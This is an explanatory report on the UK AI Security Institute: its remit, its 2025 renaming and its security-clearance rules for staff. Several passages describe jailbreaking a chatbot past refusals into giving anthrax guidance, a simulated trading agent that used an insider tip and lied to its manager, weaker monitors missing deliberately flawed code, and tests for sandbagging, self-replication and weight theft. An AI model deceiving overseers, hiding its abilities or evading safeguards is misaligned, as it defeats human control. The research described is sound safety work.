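# The UK AI Security Institute: combining security-cleared work with public AI safety research

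## What the institute is and what security clearance means

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, study ways to make them safer, and tell ministers what they find. Some staff hold high security clearances and work with the intelligence and defence agencies. Others work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and publish their papers openly.

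### What AISI does

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its task on its website as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Much of its work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. AISI concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and several developers let it test models before public release. Some teams study misuse, such as how much a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Others look for signs of a possible loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They test whether models can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade the controls on them.

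*مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes one such test, which the journalists Satariano and Mozur watched in the spring of 2026. Four AISI staff were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a purpose-built algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. Xander Davies, who leads the red team (staff who attack a system to find its weak points), told the reporters that AISI passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back. His team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT.

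The AI Security Institute publishes reports on other tests. One report compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

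AISI also studies remedies, including alignment, safeguards against misuse, and what the field calls control, which means overseeing an AI system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. It gives away much of its testing software, including a tool named Inspect, and is putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers.

The institute's advice to ministers mostly stays private, but one example became public in November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), described the risks of AI systems that help to build their successors. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but stressed how uncertain they were. The Russian business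 site Inc. Russia reported in more detail that the directors drew on three years of AISI research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups. Many of the figures were the developers' own internal estimates, which AISI could not fully check from outside.

AISI is not a regulator and cannot fine companies, block releases or compel anyone to hand over a model. In his response to the letter, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The industry standards that AISI was then drafting were voluntary. But Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The case for the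 present arrangement is that a company may show more to researchers who want to help fix a fault than to officials who could punish it for having one.

### From taskforce to institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who went on to chair the institute. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. AISI tells job applicants that the government wanted technical expertise on AI at the centre of government. Ollie Ilott, one of the founding directors, came straight from the Prime Minister's private office, where he had led the domestic affairs team, according to his biography from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI.

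Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Burnham's government moved it into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026.

In mid-2026, AISI's senior staff came from both national security and AI research, which the institute tries to combine. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who ran the science, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Irving is no longer chief scientist, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

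### The agencies around it

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepts and analyses communications and helps to protect the government's own. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that deals openly with the public, advising organisations on cyber defence and taking reports of attacks. According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

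The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence, including work on protection against chemical and biological weapons at its Porton Down site. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in 2024, brings agencies and universities together to study how AI affects national security. The Home Office is responsible for policing, immigration and counter-terrorism, so it deals with much of the crime that AI might make easier.

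### Official, Secret and Top Secret

Nearly everything these agencies might share with AISI has a security classification. The *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* (2024) defines the British government's three tiers by how much harm a leak would do and how capable the likely attackers are.

- OFFICIAL covers most public-sector information. A leak could do no more than moderate damage. Staff add the marking -SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL material that they do not mean to release and that would interest a hostile actor, an activist or the press, but this does not create a fourth tier.
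- SECRET covers very sensitive information whose exposure could threaten someone's life or seriously damage Britain's security, its foreign relations or its financial stability. It has to sit on secure networks with their own dedicated physical equipment.
- TOP SECRET covers exceptionally sensitive material that directly supports the national security of Britain or its allies, and it needs an extremely high assurance of protection from every kind of threat.

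The scheme covers all information that anyone creates for the government, whether or not it concerns defence. A draft paper on alignment theory by an AISI employee is therefore OFFICIAL from the moment of writing. Staff can still mark OFFICIAL material for public release, but not SECRET or TOP SECRET material.

### How the state decides whom to trust

Vetting is how a state decides who may see its secrets. Officials look into a person's past, finances and connections for signs that he or she might pass secrets on, whether from sympathy with an adversary, under pressure or for money. A clearance means that the officials found no sufficient reason to refuse it.

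The department responsible for a job decides which level of clearance it needs, and United Kingdom Security Vetting is the main government body that provides clearances. People cannot get clearance on their own, because an employer has to sponsor them.

The government's *National security vetting* (2024) explains that each level adds to the checks of the level below. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) applies to everyone with any access to government assets, including temporary staff and contractors, and is formally a pre-employment check, not a clearance. The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work in the UK, employment history, and any "unspent" criminal convictions, meaning those the person must still declare by law.

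For a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the applicant also fills in a security questionnaire. Officials then check the employer's records, the applicant's full criminal record, including spent convictions, and the files of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. If something remains unclear, they may interview the applicant.

A Security Check (SC) adds the applicant's credit and financial history. Debt matters here because it gives other people something to exploit.

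Developed Vetting (DV) goes much further. Officials review all of the applicant's assets, debts, income and spending, including anything held jointly with a spouse or partner. A trained investigator interviews the applicant at length and then interviews their referees.

| UK level | What it ordinarily allows | Longest time before formal review | Nearest US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | OFFICIAL information; in exceptional cases, supervised access to SECRET | None listed | None; a basic pre-employment check |
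| CTC | Work close to people, material or sites that terrorists might target | 10 years | No close match |
| SC | Regular, unsupervised access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | 10 years | Secret |
| DV | Regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | 7 years | Top Secret, or TS/SCI |

Some contractors holding CTC or SC face review sooner, and a department can shorten the period for anyone it thinks a higher risk.

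The American column is only a rough guide. The United States still has a Confidential tier below Secret, which Britain dropped in 2014. TS/SCI means a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence divided into compartments to protect its sources and methods. Holders also need approval for each compartment. British codeword material works in a similar way. Any access to it at TOP SECRET requires DV, while posts that involve SECRET codeword material require an Enhanced Security Check, a level between SC and DV. Some American intelligence agencies also give applicants a polygraph test, which is not part of the British checks for DV. A clearance from one country does not automatically give access to the other's classified material, although Britain requires SC or DV for certain classified material it receives from abroad.

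Clearance does not give access to every classified file in the UK either. Officials are supposed to show classified information only to people who need it for their work, a principle called need-to-know. Someone with DV in one part of government may therefore never see what a colleague with the same clearance reads every day. The government's classification policy pairs need-to-know with a need-to-share principle, so that people who need the information get it.

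Not every job at the AI Security Institute (AISI) requires vetting. For jobs that do, AISI tells applicants that a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) or Security Check (SC) usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten.

### Two researchers in one building

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting in London for a software engineer in its chemical and biological team, which it lists under "Risks", and a workstream leader in its alignment team, listed under "Solutions". Researchers in these two teams would want rather different things from the state.

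A researcher who studies bioweapon risk wants to know whether a model gives real help to somebody trying to make a weapon. Much of what a chatbot can tell her about pathogens is already in textbooks, so a long and fluent answer is weak evidence of real help. To pick out the dangerous parts, she needs to know where would-be attackers tend to fail and which groups are trying. Intelligence and defence agencies hold much of that knowledge as classified information. Without clearance she can still test models, but she may be testing for the wrong thing. She also can't publish everything she finds, because a full account would include the prompts that worked and the recipe the model gave. When Satariano and Mozur reported on the anthrax test, their newspaper agreed to withhold even the name of the chatbot.

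Her colleague works on alignment theory. He might be trying to prove that some training method would keep a system honest even when it knows more than its supervisors. No experiment can yet settle whether he is right, because such systems do not exist. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. In such a field, people find mistakes mainly by reading each other's arguments and trying to break them, and most of the people who could do this work in universities and companies, many of them outside Britain. The developers who train the models also need to see his result. If it were in a SECRET file, very few of the people who could correct or use it would ever see it.

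Combining security-cleared work and public research in one organisation creates problems for both. An agency may hesitate to share a sensitive report with a body whose staff publish, speak at conferences and later return to AI companies. It is hard to tell how often this happens, since agencies do not publish what they have held back. If a theorist gets a clearance and reads classified material, someone may have to check his later papers for traces of it, and outside readers will not know whether he left anything out. Researchers who distrust intelligence agencies may decide not to work with him.

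Separate institutes would avoid some of this, but the two lines of work depend on each other. If a model can recognise that it is being tested and gives weaker answers than it could, the weapons researcher's results would understate the danger. She would then need a colleague who understands how a model comes to behave that way. That colleague would need to know what the model was hiding, and she might not be allowed to share all of it.

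## Setting the remit: the 2025 change from safety to security

The institute can bring together weapons researchers and alignment theorists only while its remit covers both fields. That remit changed in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that its work would stay the same. Some critics thought he had dropped an important part of that work, and others thought he was steering the institute towards defence. The debate hardly touched on alignment, although ministers could easily have excluded it from a remit about security.

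### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on serious AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

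The government also said AISI would assess the risks of frontier models with Dstl, the defence laboratory, and work with LASR, the NCSC and the wider national security community. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study crime and security problems, including ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

Every risk on that list involves someone using AI to do harm. The press release does not mention alignment or loss of control, where the danger comes from the system itself. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that AISI's scientists also "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks from the models themselves. He said that losing oversight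 and control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

In the speech, Kyle also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The government would share the results with allies but not discuss them publicly. He assured companies that the tests were not a barrier to market access.

### The letter and the statement to Parliament

On 24 February Kyle explained the change to Parliament in a written statement to the House and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The two documents share many sentences, but the differences between them and the press release matter for working out AISI's remit.

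In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would handle questions of bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. As he described them, neither programme would test new frontier models for bias before their release, which AISI was well placed to do.

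Kyle (2025) made a stronger claim about the past in his written statement, telling MPs that the new name better reflected AISI's essential remit and "the priorities that they have always focused on". Ten days earlier the government had announced that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of its approach to AI, but Kyle now wrote that they would "continue to be a driving principle". There was the same tension in the press release, where the government quoted Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" and a few paragraphs later called the day's announcement a "reset".

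Kyle included loss of control in both documents, but in a weaker form. He kept the reference to Bengio's report and the warning about risks from the models themselves, but left out the word "catastrophic" and any mention of human control. He put the subject near the end, among the risks of tomorrow. The statement to MPs has one sentence that the letter lacks, saying that AISI "will be critical to this mission". An alignment researcher who needed to show that the minister wanted her work would have had to rely on that sentence and the speech.

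### What AISI studied before and after

AISI had a better case than its critics allowed for saying that its work had always been about security. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT put both safety and security in scope and argued that only governments could run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The summit at which Sunak launched AISI also concentrated on misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, although the organisers added that they did not mean to minimise wider harms to society. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, therefore had some justification for saying in the 2025 press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

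But the founding remit was much wider than that. DSIT gave AISI the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and listed four areas for its early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, which could help people carry out cyber-attacks, build weapons or run disinformation campaigns
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and effects on democracy
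- the safety and security of AI systems, including how easily an attacker can break their safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Ministers described the same range of risks in public. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* covered risks from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely. A written statement of 9 November 2023, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), covered that range too.

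AISI did act on the part about bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published an experiment on whether language models give teenagers different career advice depending on their sex or their parents' occupations. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, then had a model act as a friend and recommend a career. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4% of the time. When told that the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. AISI designed this test itself, a year before Kyle told MPs that its priorities had always been the ones he listed.

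The word "always" was therefore wrong, although AISI was already giving bias less priority before the renaming. In the same publication, AISI said it planned to shift its societal impacts work towards psychological effects and effects on people's beliefs.

Loss of control, by contrast, was part of AISI's work from the beginning. For the Bletchley summit, AISI presented demonstrations by outside groups. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave a simulated trading agent an illegal insider tip. The agent used the tip about 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, had one model write deliberately flawed code and a weaker model check it. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time. AISI warned that the Apollo result was a single example and did not show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

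#### The research agenda of May 2025

AISI published its first full research agenda under the new name in early May 2025, and the trade body techUK (2025) was summarising it for members by 6 May. *Our Research Agenda* divides AISI's research on risks into six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI withheld all detail on dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that could also help someone cause harm, and said it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives.

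The work on autonomous systems mostly concerned loss of control. AISI had built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including one in which the model had to smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job. It also planned to test for sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. A model might misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, wait until a date after the tests to misbehave, or recognise that it was being tested and underperform.

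The agenda also had separate sections on control and alignment. The control team had built simulations of AI companies' computer systems, where it could check whether monitoring would catch an AI system that tried to steal weights or secrets, run copies of itself without permission, or sabotage safety research.

AISI's alignment work started from the view that nobody knows a reliable way to stop sufficiently capable AI systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm. Its researchers planned to write safety case sketches, which outline the argument needed to show that a system is safe, and use them to find the steps that nobody can yet justify. They chose honesty as their first subject because a dishonest system could conceal its other problems. Part of the plan was to look for mathematical proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, *if* its training has converged,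 meaning that it has settled at the point the training aims for. They would then need separate theory and experiments to show that training does converge in practice.

One training method AISI examined was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide who is right. A known weakness is that a dishonest system can sometimes quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to refute. AISI hoped to find a way round this, probably under assumptions that it would later have to relax.

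The day after publication, the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote on the forum LessWrong that it was concerned about systems that pursue seriously harmful courses of action outside human control, which is a different concern from people misusing AI.

The research areas listed on AISI's website in mid-2026 are close to those in its agenda of a year earlier, but some topics in the 2023 paper are no longer listed.

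| Topic | DSIT's launch paper, 2023 | AISI's agenda, May 2025 | AISI's website, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes, without detail | Not among the examples, though the team was hiring |
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Not a separate area | Yes, with its own team | Not among the examples |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No |
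| Privacy harms | Yes | No separate area | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes, as human influence | Yes |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes, as societal resilience | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as autonomy and control |
| Alignment | Not by name | Yes, with its own team | Yes |

The website gives only examples, so a topic it doesn't mention may still have a team. For example, the chemical and biological group was advertising for a scientist until September 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

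Alignment was more prominent after the renaming. In 2023 DSIT had promised foundational research into safer AI systems, but its example projects included tools for finding bias in training data and reducing filter bubbles, and none was called alignment. Kyle's claim that the work would not change was therefore roughly right about misuse and loss of control, but it was wrong about bias and understated the greater emphasis on alignment.

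### How people read the change

Kyle and Hogarth presented the new name as a better label for what AISI already did. The name may also have made the work easier to defend to politicians who disliked talk of "safety", but Kyle did not give this as a reason, and the idea is an inference from the timing. Three days before Kyle's speech, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that he was not there to talk about AI safety. On the same day as Kyle's speech, and at the same conference, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech. An institute that tested American models for bias and misinformation would have been easy to attack, and AISI needed American companies to let it test their models.

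Later events fit this account, at least for alignment. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for staff in its control and alignment teams, whose stated purpose was "to counter loss of control". By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, had chosen 60 projects, and the project's total funding, including money from partners, had reached £27 million. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

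None of this shows that the name was responsible. The extra money came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during tests, which probably gave ministers a stronger reason to fund AISI than any name could. There would be better evidence that the name protects AISI if its alignment work had survived a government that wanted to cut it, but that has not happened yet.

Others thought the change narrowed the institute's remit. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that safety had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact also objected, and described AISI as having lost its focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech. Copyright was not one of the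 four areas DSIT set out for evaluation in 2023. Kyle replied in his letter to Onwurah that his department was still working on bias, but outside AISI.

These critics were right about bias, and the loss was real. The career test is a good example. Language models advise a great many people, and one can steer poorer teenagers away from a well-paid job without anyone misusing it. A company may have little reason to check for that, and AISI had already shown that it could do so. The 2025 agenda includes no successor to the test.

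But the critics overestimated how much other work would end. In 2025 AISI made societal resilience a new research activity, covering people's overreliance on AI, disruption to the labour market and the mass spread of AI-generated content. Its human influence team studied whether AI systems could manipulate people, including through the emotional bonds that users form with chatbots. In one study, a player in an online chat tried to work out the gender of another player, who sometimes lied, and a chatbot could take either role. AISI justified the study partly as research on loss of control, since a system that can read and mislead people is harder to keep in check. In July 2026 AISI's home page featured its large study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*. Much of the research on what had been called societal impacts therefore continued, provided it could be connected to manipulation or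 large-scale instability, which was harder to do for unfair treatment of individuals.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about defence. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the prospect that AISI might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to the systems being approved before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* also described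 the change as a move from prevention to defence, but focused on AISI fighting crime and security threats.

Kyle had already answered part of this at the Munich conference, where he said that AISI would work with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier models. That is a different job from approving AI for the armed forces. The published agenda supports his account, since none of its six risk areas is about military use of AI. It does include work on some of the weaknesses that Khlaaf had in mind, such as data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. But the agenda is not conclusive, because AISI withheld part of its plans and outsiders cannot see what it does for the agencies.

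Khlaaf's point about industry has held up better. AISI's agenda describes it as an "independent technical partner" to AI companies, and it relies on their consent to test models before release. On the day it was renamed, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and support scientific research. A separate part of the technology department had negotiated the agreement, but the government was now both a possible customer of Anthropic and an examiner of its models.

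A job advertisement from early 2026 suggests that AISI's interest in alignment has also shaped its work with the security agencies. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* describes a new team that would study how loss of control could come about and what the government could do to prevent it. A repost adds that the team would draw on expertise found only inside government, "especially the national security community". AISI thought that it could produce better models of the risk than universities or companies had.

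### The American renaming

The United States renamed its own institute less than four months after Britain. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He asked CAISI to evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for back doors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Both governments had dropped the word "safety" but kept weapons and cyber-attacks on their lists. Lutnick's announcement did not mention human control, which Kyle had raised in Munich, or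 risks from the models themselves, which Kyle had described to MPs. CAISI's staff could still study these alignment risks, but they would have had to argue that the risks were demonstrable.

### Which wording protects alignment research

The British press release shows how a remit defined by a list of threats can leave alignment research without a secure place. If the remit covers only what criminals, terrorists and hostile states might do with AI, research into why a system might deceive its own developers has no obvious place in it. Researchers can argue that an attacker might exploit the same flaw, but this makes their work look like a branch of cybersecurity and gives managers a reason to fund only the part that stops attackers.

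A remit that names loss of control avoids this, because it covers the harm whether or not a hostile person is involved. AISI took this approach in its own hiring, and in its grants it asked how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", according to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. That phrase is broad enough to include most alignment research but still sounds like security work. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments to a cyber security bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If Parliament passes them, the term will have a legal basis, which Kyle's letter did not give it.

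One passage of AISI's 2025 agenda gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or pose threats to national security", while another describes the chosen risk areas as those that could cause such harm "and pose threats to national security". Under the first wording, alignment research qualifies if one accepts that an out-of-control system could do great damage. Under the second, someone must also persuade security officials that the research addresses a particular threat to national security. AISI does not seem to have treated the difference as important, but a later director looking for savings could use it to justify cutting alignment research.

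Lutnick's word "demonstrable" is riskier still. Alignment research is largely about systems that do not exist yet, so someone who read the word strictly could reject much of the theoretical work until the danger had appeared. Kyle's phrase "risks of tomorrow" covered this work but made it easier for ministers to postpone it. The founding paper was better on this point, because in it DSIT told AISI to study "any future developments" as well as current capabilities, and said AISI's purpose was to avoid surprise.

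Even a clearly worded remit may not last, because ministers can change it. DSIT named bias in a paper it presented to Parliament, and Kyle removed it fifteen months later with a press release. Ministers have so far been more favourable to alignment. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office proposed an international agreement on AI whose first principle was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. This is close to a definition of alignment and control. Burnham called the proposal a compact on AI safety, using the word that Kyle had removed from AISI's name.

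Calling alignment a security matter also gives officials a reason to treat the results as sensitive, even when other researchers need to read and criticise them. In 2025 AISI sensibly published its alignment plans in detail and withheld its plans for dual-use science. But this was its own judgement, and a more cautious director could have withheld more under the same term, "collective security". A remit could settle the point in advance by naming loss of control as a risk in its own right, including in systems that nobody has built yet, and by making publication the norm for alignment research unless someone can identify the harm it would do.

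## Deciding which staff need clearance

AISI's remit covers both weapons and alignment, so it decides post by post which staff need access to classified information. People who join the chemical and biological team must pass Developed Vetting (DV), the hardest of the three main levels of clearance, while an alignment researcher may need only the basic personnel check. AISI's job advertisements state which checks applicants must pass and how long they should have lived in Britain.

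### What AISI asks of applicants

AISI includes the same general terms in its technical job advertisements. New staff must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), and AISI has a "strong preference" for people who could get a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC). AISI says it will tell applicants if a post needs more than that. According to its *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas. For other posts, it needs people with Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or some other qualifying status.

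Alignment research falls under the general terms. The AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* advertisement (2025) was for someone to manage a team of complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists and to help recruit more, "often world-leading experts in their domain". Many of these experts live abroad, and AISI would lose them if they first had to live in Britain for several years. AISI offered the same terms in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for the model transparency team, which studies whether tests and monitoring still work once models notice them or hide their reasoning.

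The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement also uses the general terms, even though the team attacks the safeguards that stop frontier models from helping with dangerous tasks. Some members may hold higher clearances, but AISI did not make this a condition of the job. Its managers evidently do not think that every dangerous subject calls for vetting. A researcher can get past a chatbot's refusals without knowing which groups are trying to build a weapon, but the chem-bio staff who judge whether the chatbot's answer would help such a group do need to know.

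AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice for its chem-bio team makes every appointment conditional on Developed Vetting (DV). AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* advertisement also reserves the post for UK nationals, including dual nationals. The engineer must pass a Security Check (SC) and may need DV later. AISI did not reserve its post for a scientist working on biological models, but the scientist must pass SC and then DV.

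Security engineers also need SC, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement. They may never read an intelligence report, but they build the systems that protect AISI's models and data. The government's *National security vetting* says SC is also for people who do not handle secrets but could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage".

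No public AISI advertisement seems to give clearance terms for its cyber team. A rough comparison is the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. When it sought an offensive-security researcher to look for ways to break into computer systems, it required candidates to be eligible for DV.

| Team and post | Date | Clearance | Nationality | UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
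| Alignment, research manager | Posted 27 May 2025 | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Almost any, under the rule for technical posts | None stated |
| Model transparency, engineer or scientist | Deadline 7 June 2026 | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Any | None stated |
| Misuse red team, engineer or scientist | Deadline 30 September 2026 | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Any | None stated |
| Security engineering, research engineer | Deadline 19 July 2026 | SC | Any | Normally the past 5 years |
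| Chem-bio, scientist (biological models) | Deadline 6 September 2026 | SC, then DV | Not reserved | Normally the past 5 years for SC; around 10 for DV |
| Chem-bio, senior software engineer | Undated | SC; possibly DV | UK nationals only | Normally the past 5 years for SC; around 10 for DV |
| Chem-bio, expression of interest | Undated | DV | Any, under the general terms | 5 of the last 10 years, with 12 months unbroken |
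| Cyber, at the Alan Turing Institute | Undated | Eligibility for DV | Applicants state current nationality and nationality at birth | Not stated |

AISI's general terms sometimes contradict the rules for a particular post. In its software engineer advertisement, for example, AISI says it can only consider UK nationals but later encourages people of any nationality to apply. In an older chem-bio advertisement, *Research Scientist*, AISI told applicants that the rule for the post overrode the general one and that DV was "largely restricted to UK nationals".

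The newer chem-bio notices do not include that warning, but nationality still seems to matter. Applicants for the biological models post must say whether they are citizens of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. AISI does not explain how it uses the answer, but these five countries share intelligence closely, so it may find it easier to bring an Australian into classified work than a Brazilian.

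AISI also does not explain why it reserved the engineer's post for UK nationals but not the scientist's, although only the scientist is certain to need DV. One possible reason is that the engineer would build the platform on which all the team's projects run, and so could reach more of the team's data. Another is that very few people know both machine learning and computational biology well enough for the scientist's job, and AISI did not want to exclude any of them by nationality.

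### How long an applicant must have lived in Britain

Vetting officials rely largely on records, which contain very little about an applicant who arrived in Britain last year. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) therefore calls for enough UK residence to make the checks meaningful, which "may range from 3 to 10 years" depending on the level of clearance. A shorter stay does not automatically rule someone out, but officials have to consider whether what they can check gives them enough assurance.

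AISI gives applicants inconsistent residence requirements for clearance. On its careers page, it says that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence, but in its advertisements for security engineering and chem-bio, it says that SC applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. For DV, it gives a figure of about ten years on the careers page and in two of the chem-bio advertisements, but in the expression of interest it asks for only five of the last ten, including one unbroken period of twelve months.

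AISI refers applicants to the government's guidance on clearance levels, but this gives no residency period for any level. The UK government's *SC* and *DV* guidance packs for applicants do not give one either, although both direct readers to the Cabinet Office policy. AISI's two-year period for SC is shorter than the three years at the bottom of the Cabinet Office's range. The Welsh parliament also asks about three years when it vets recruits, according to the Senedd's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020).

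The different figures may not break any rule, because AISI says "usually" and "normally" and the government leaves room for judgement. But someone who has lived in London for three years would think from the careers page that they could get SC, then read in the advertisement that they could not. AISI may be losing such people without knowing it, because they never apply.

The two versions of the DV rule also favour different people. Suppose a researcher was at a British university from 2017 to 2020, worked in California for four years and returned in January 2025. By the end of 2026 she would have lived in Britain for six of the last ten years, enough for the expression of interest. But she would not have the five continuous years that AISI normally wants for SC, even though SC is a lower level.

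### A researcher who arrived in January 2023

Suppose a machine-learning researcher from Brazil moved to London on 1 January 2023 and has lived there since. By December 2026 she has been in the UK for almost four years. The table shows when she would meet each published rule.

| Requirement | Period and source | When she meets it |
|---|---|---|
| BPSS | No fixed period | Already |
| CTC | 2 years (careers page) | January 2025 |
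| SC | 2 years (careers page) | January 2025 |
| SC | Normally 5 years (advertisements) | January 2028 |
| DV | 5 of the last 10 years (chem-bio expression of interest) | January 2028 |
| DV | Around 10 years (careers page and other chem-bio advertisements) | About January 2033 |
| Reserved post | British nationality | Only if she becomes a British citizen |

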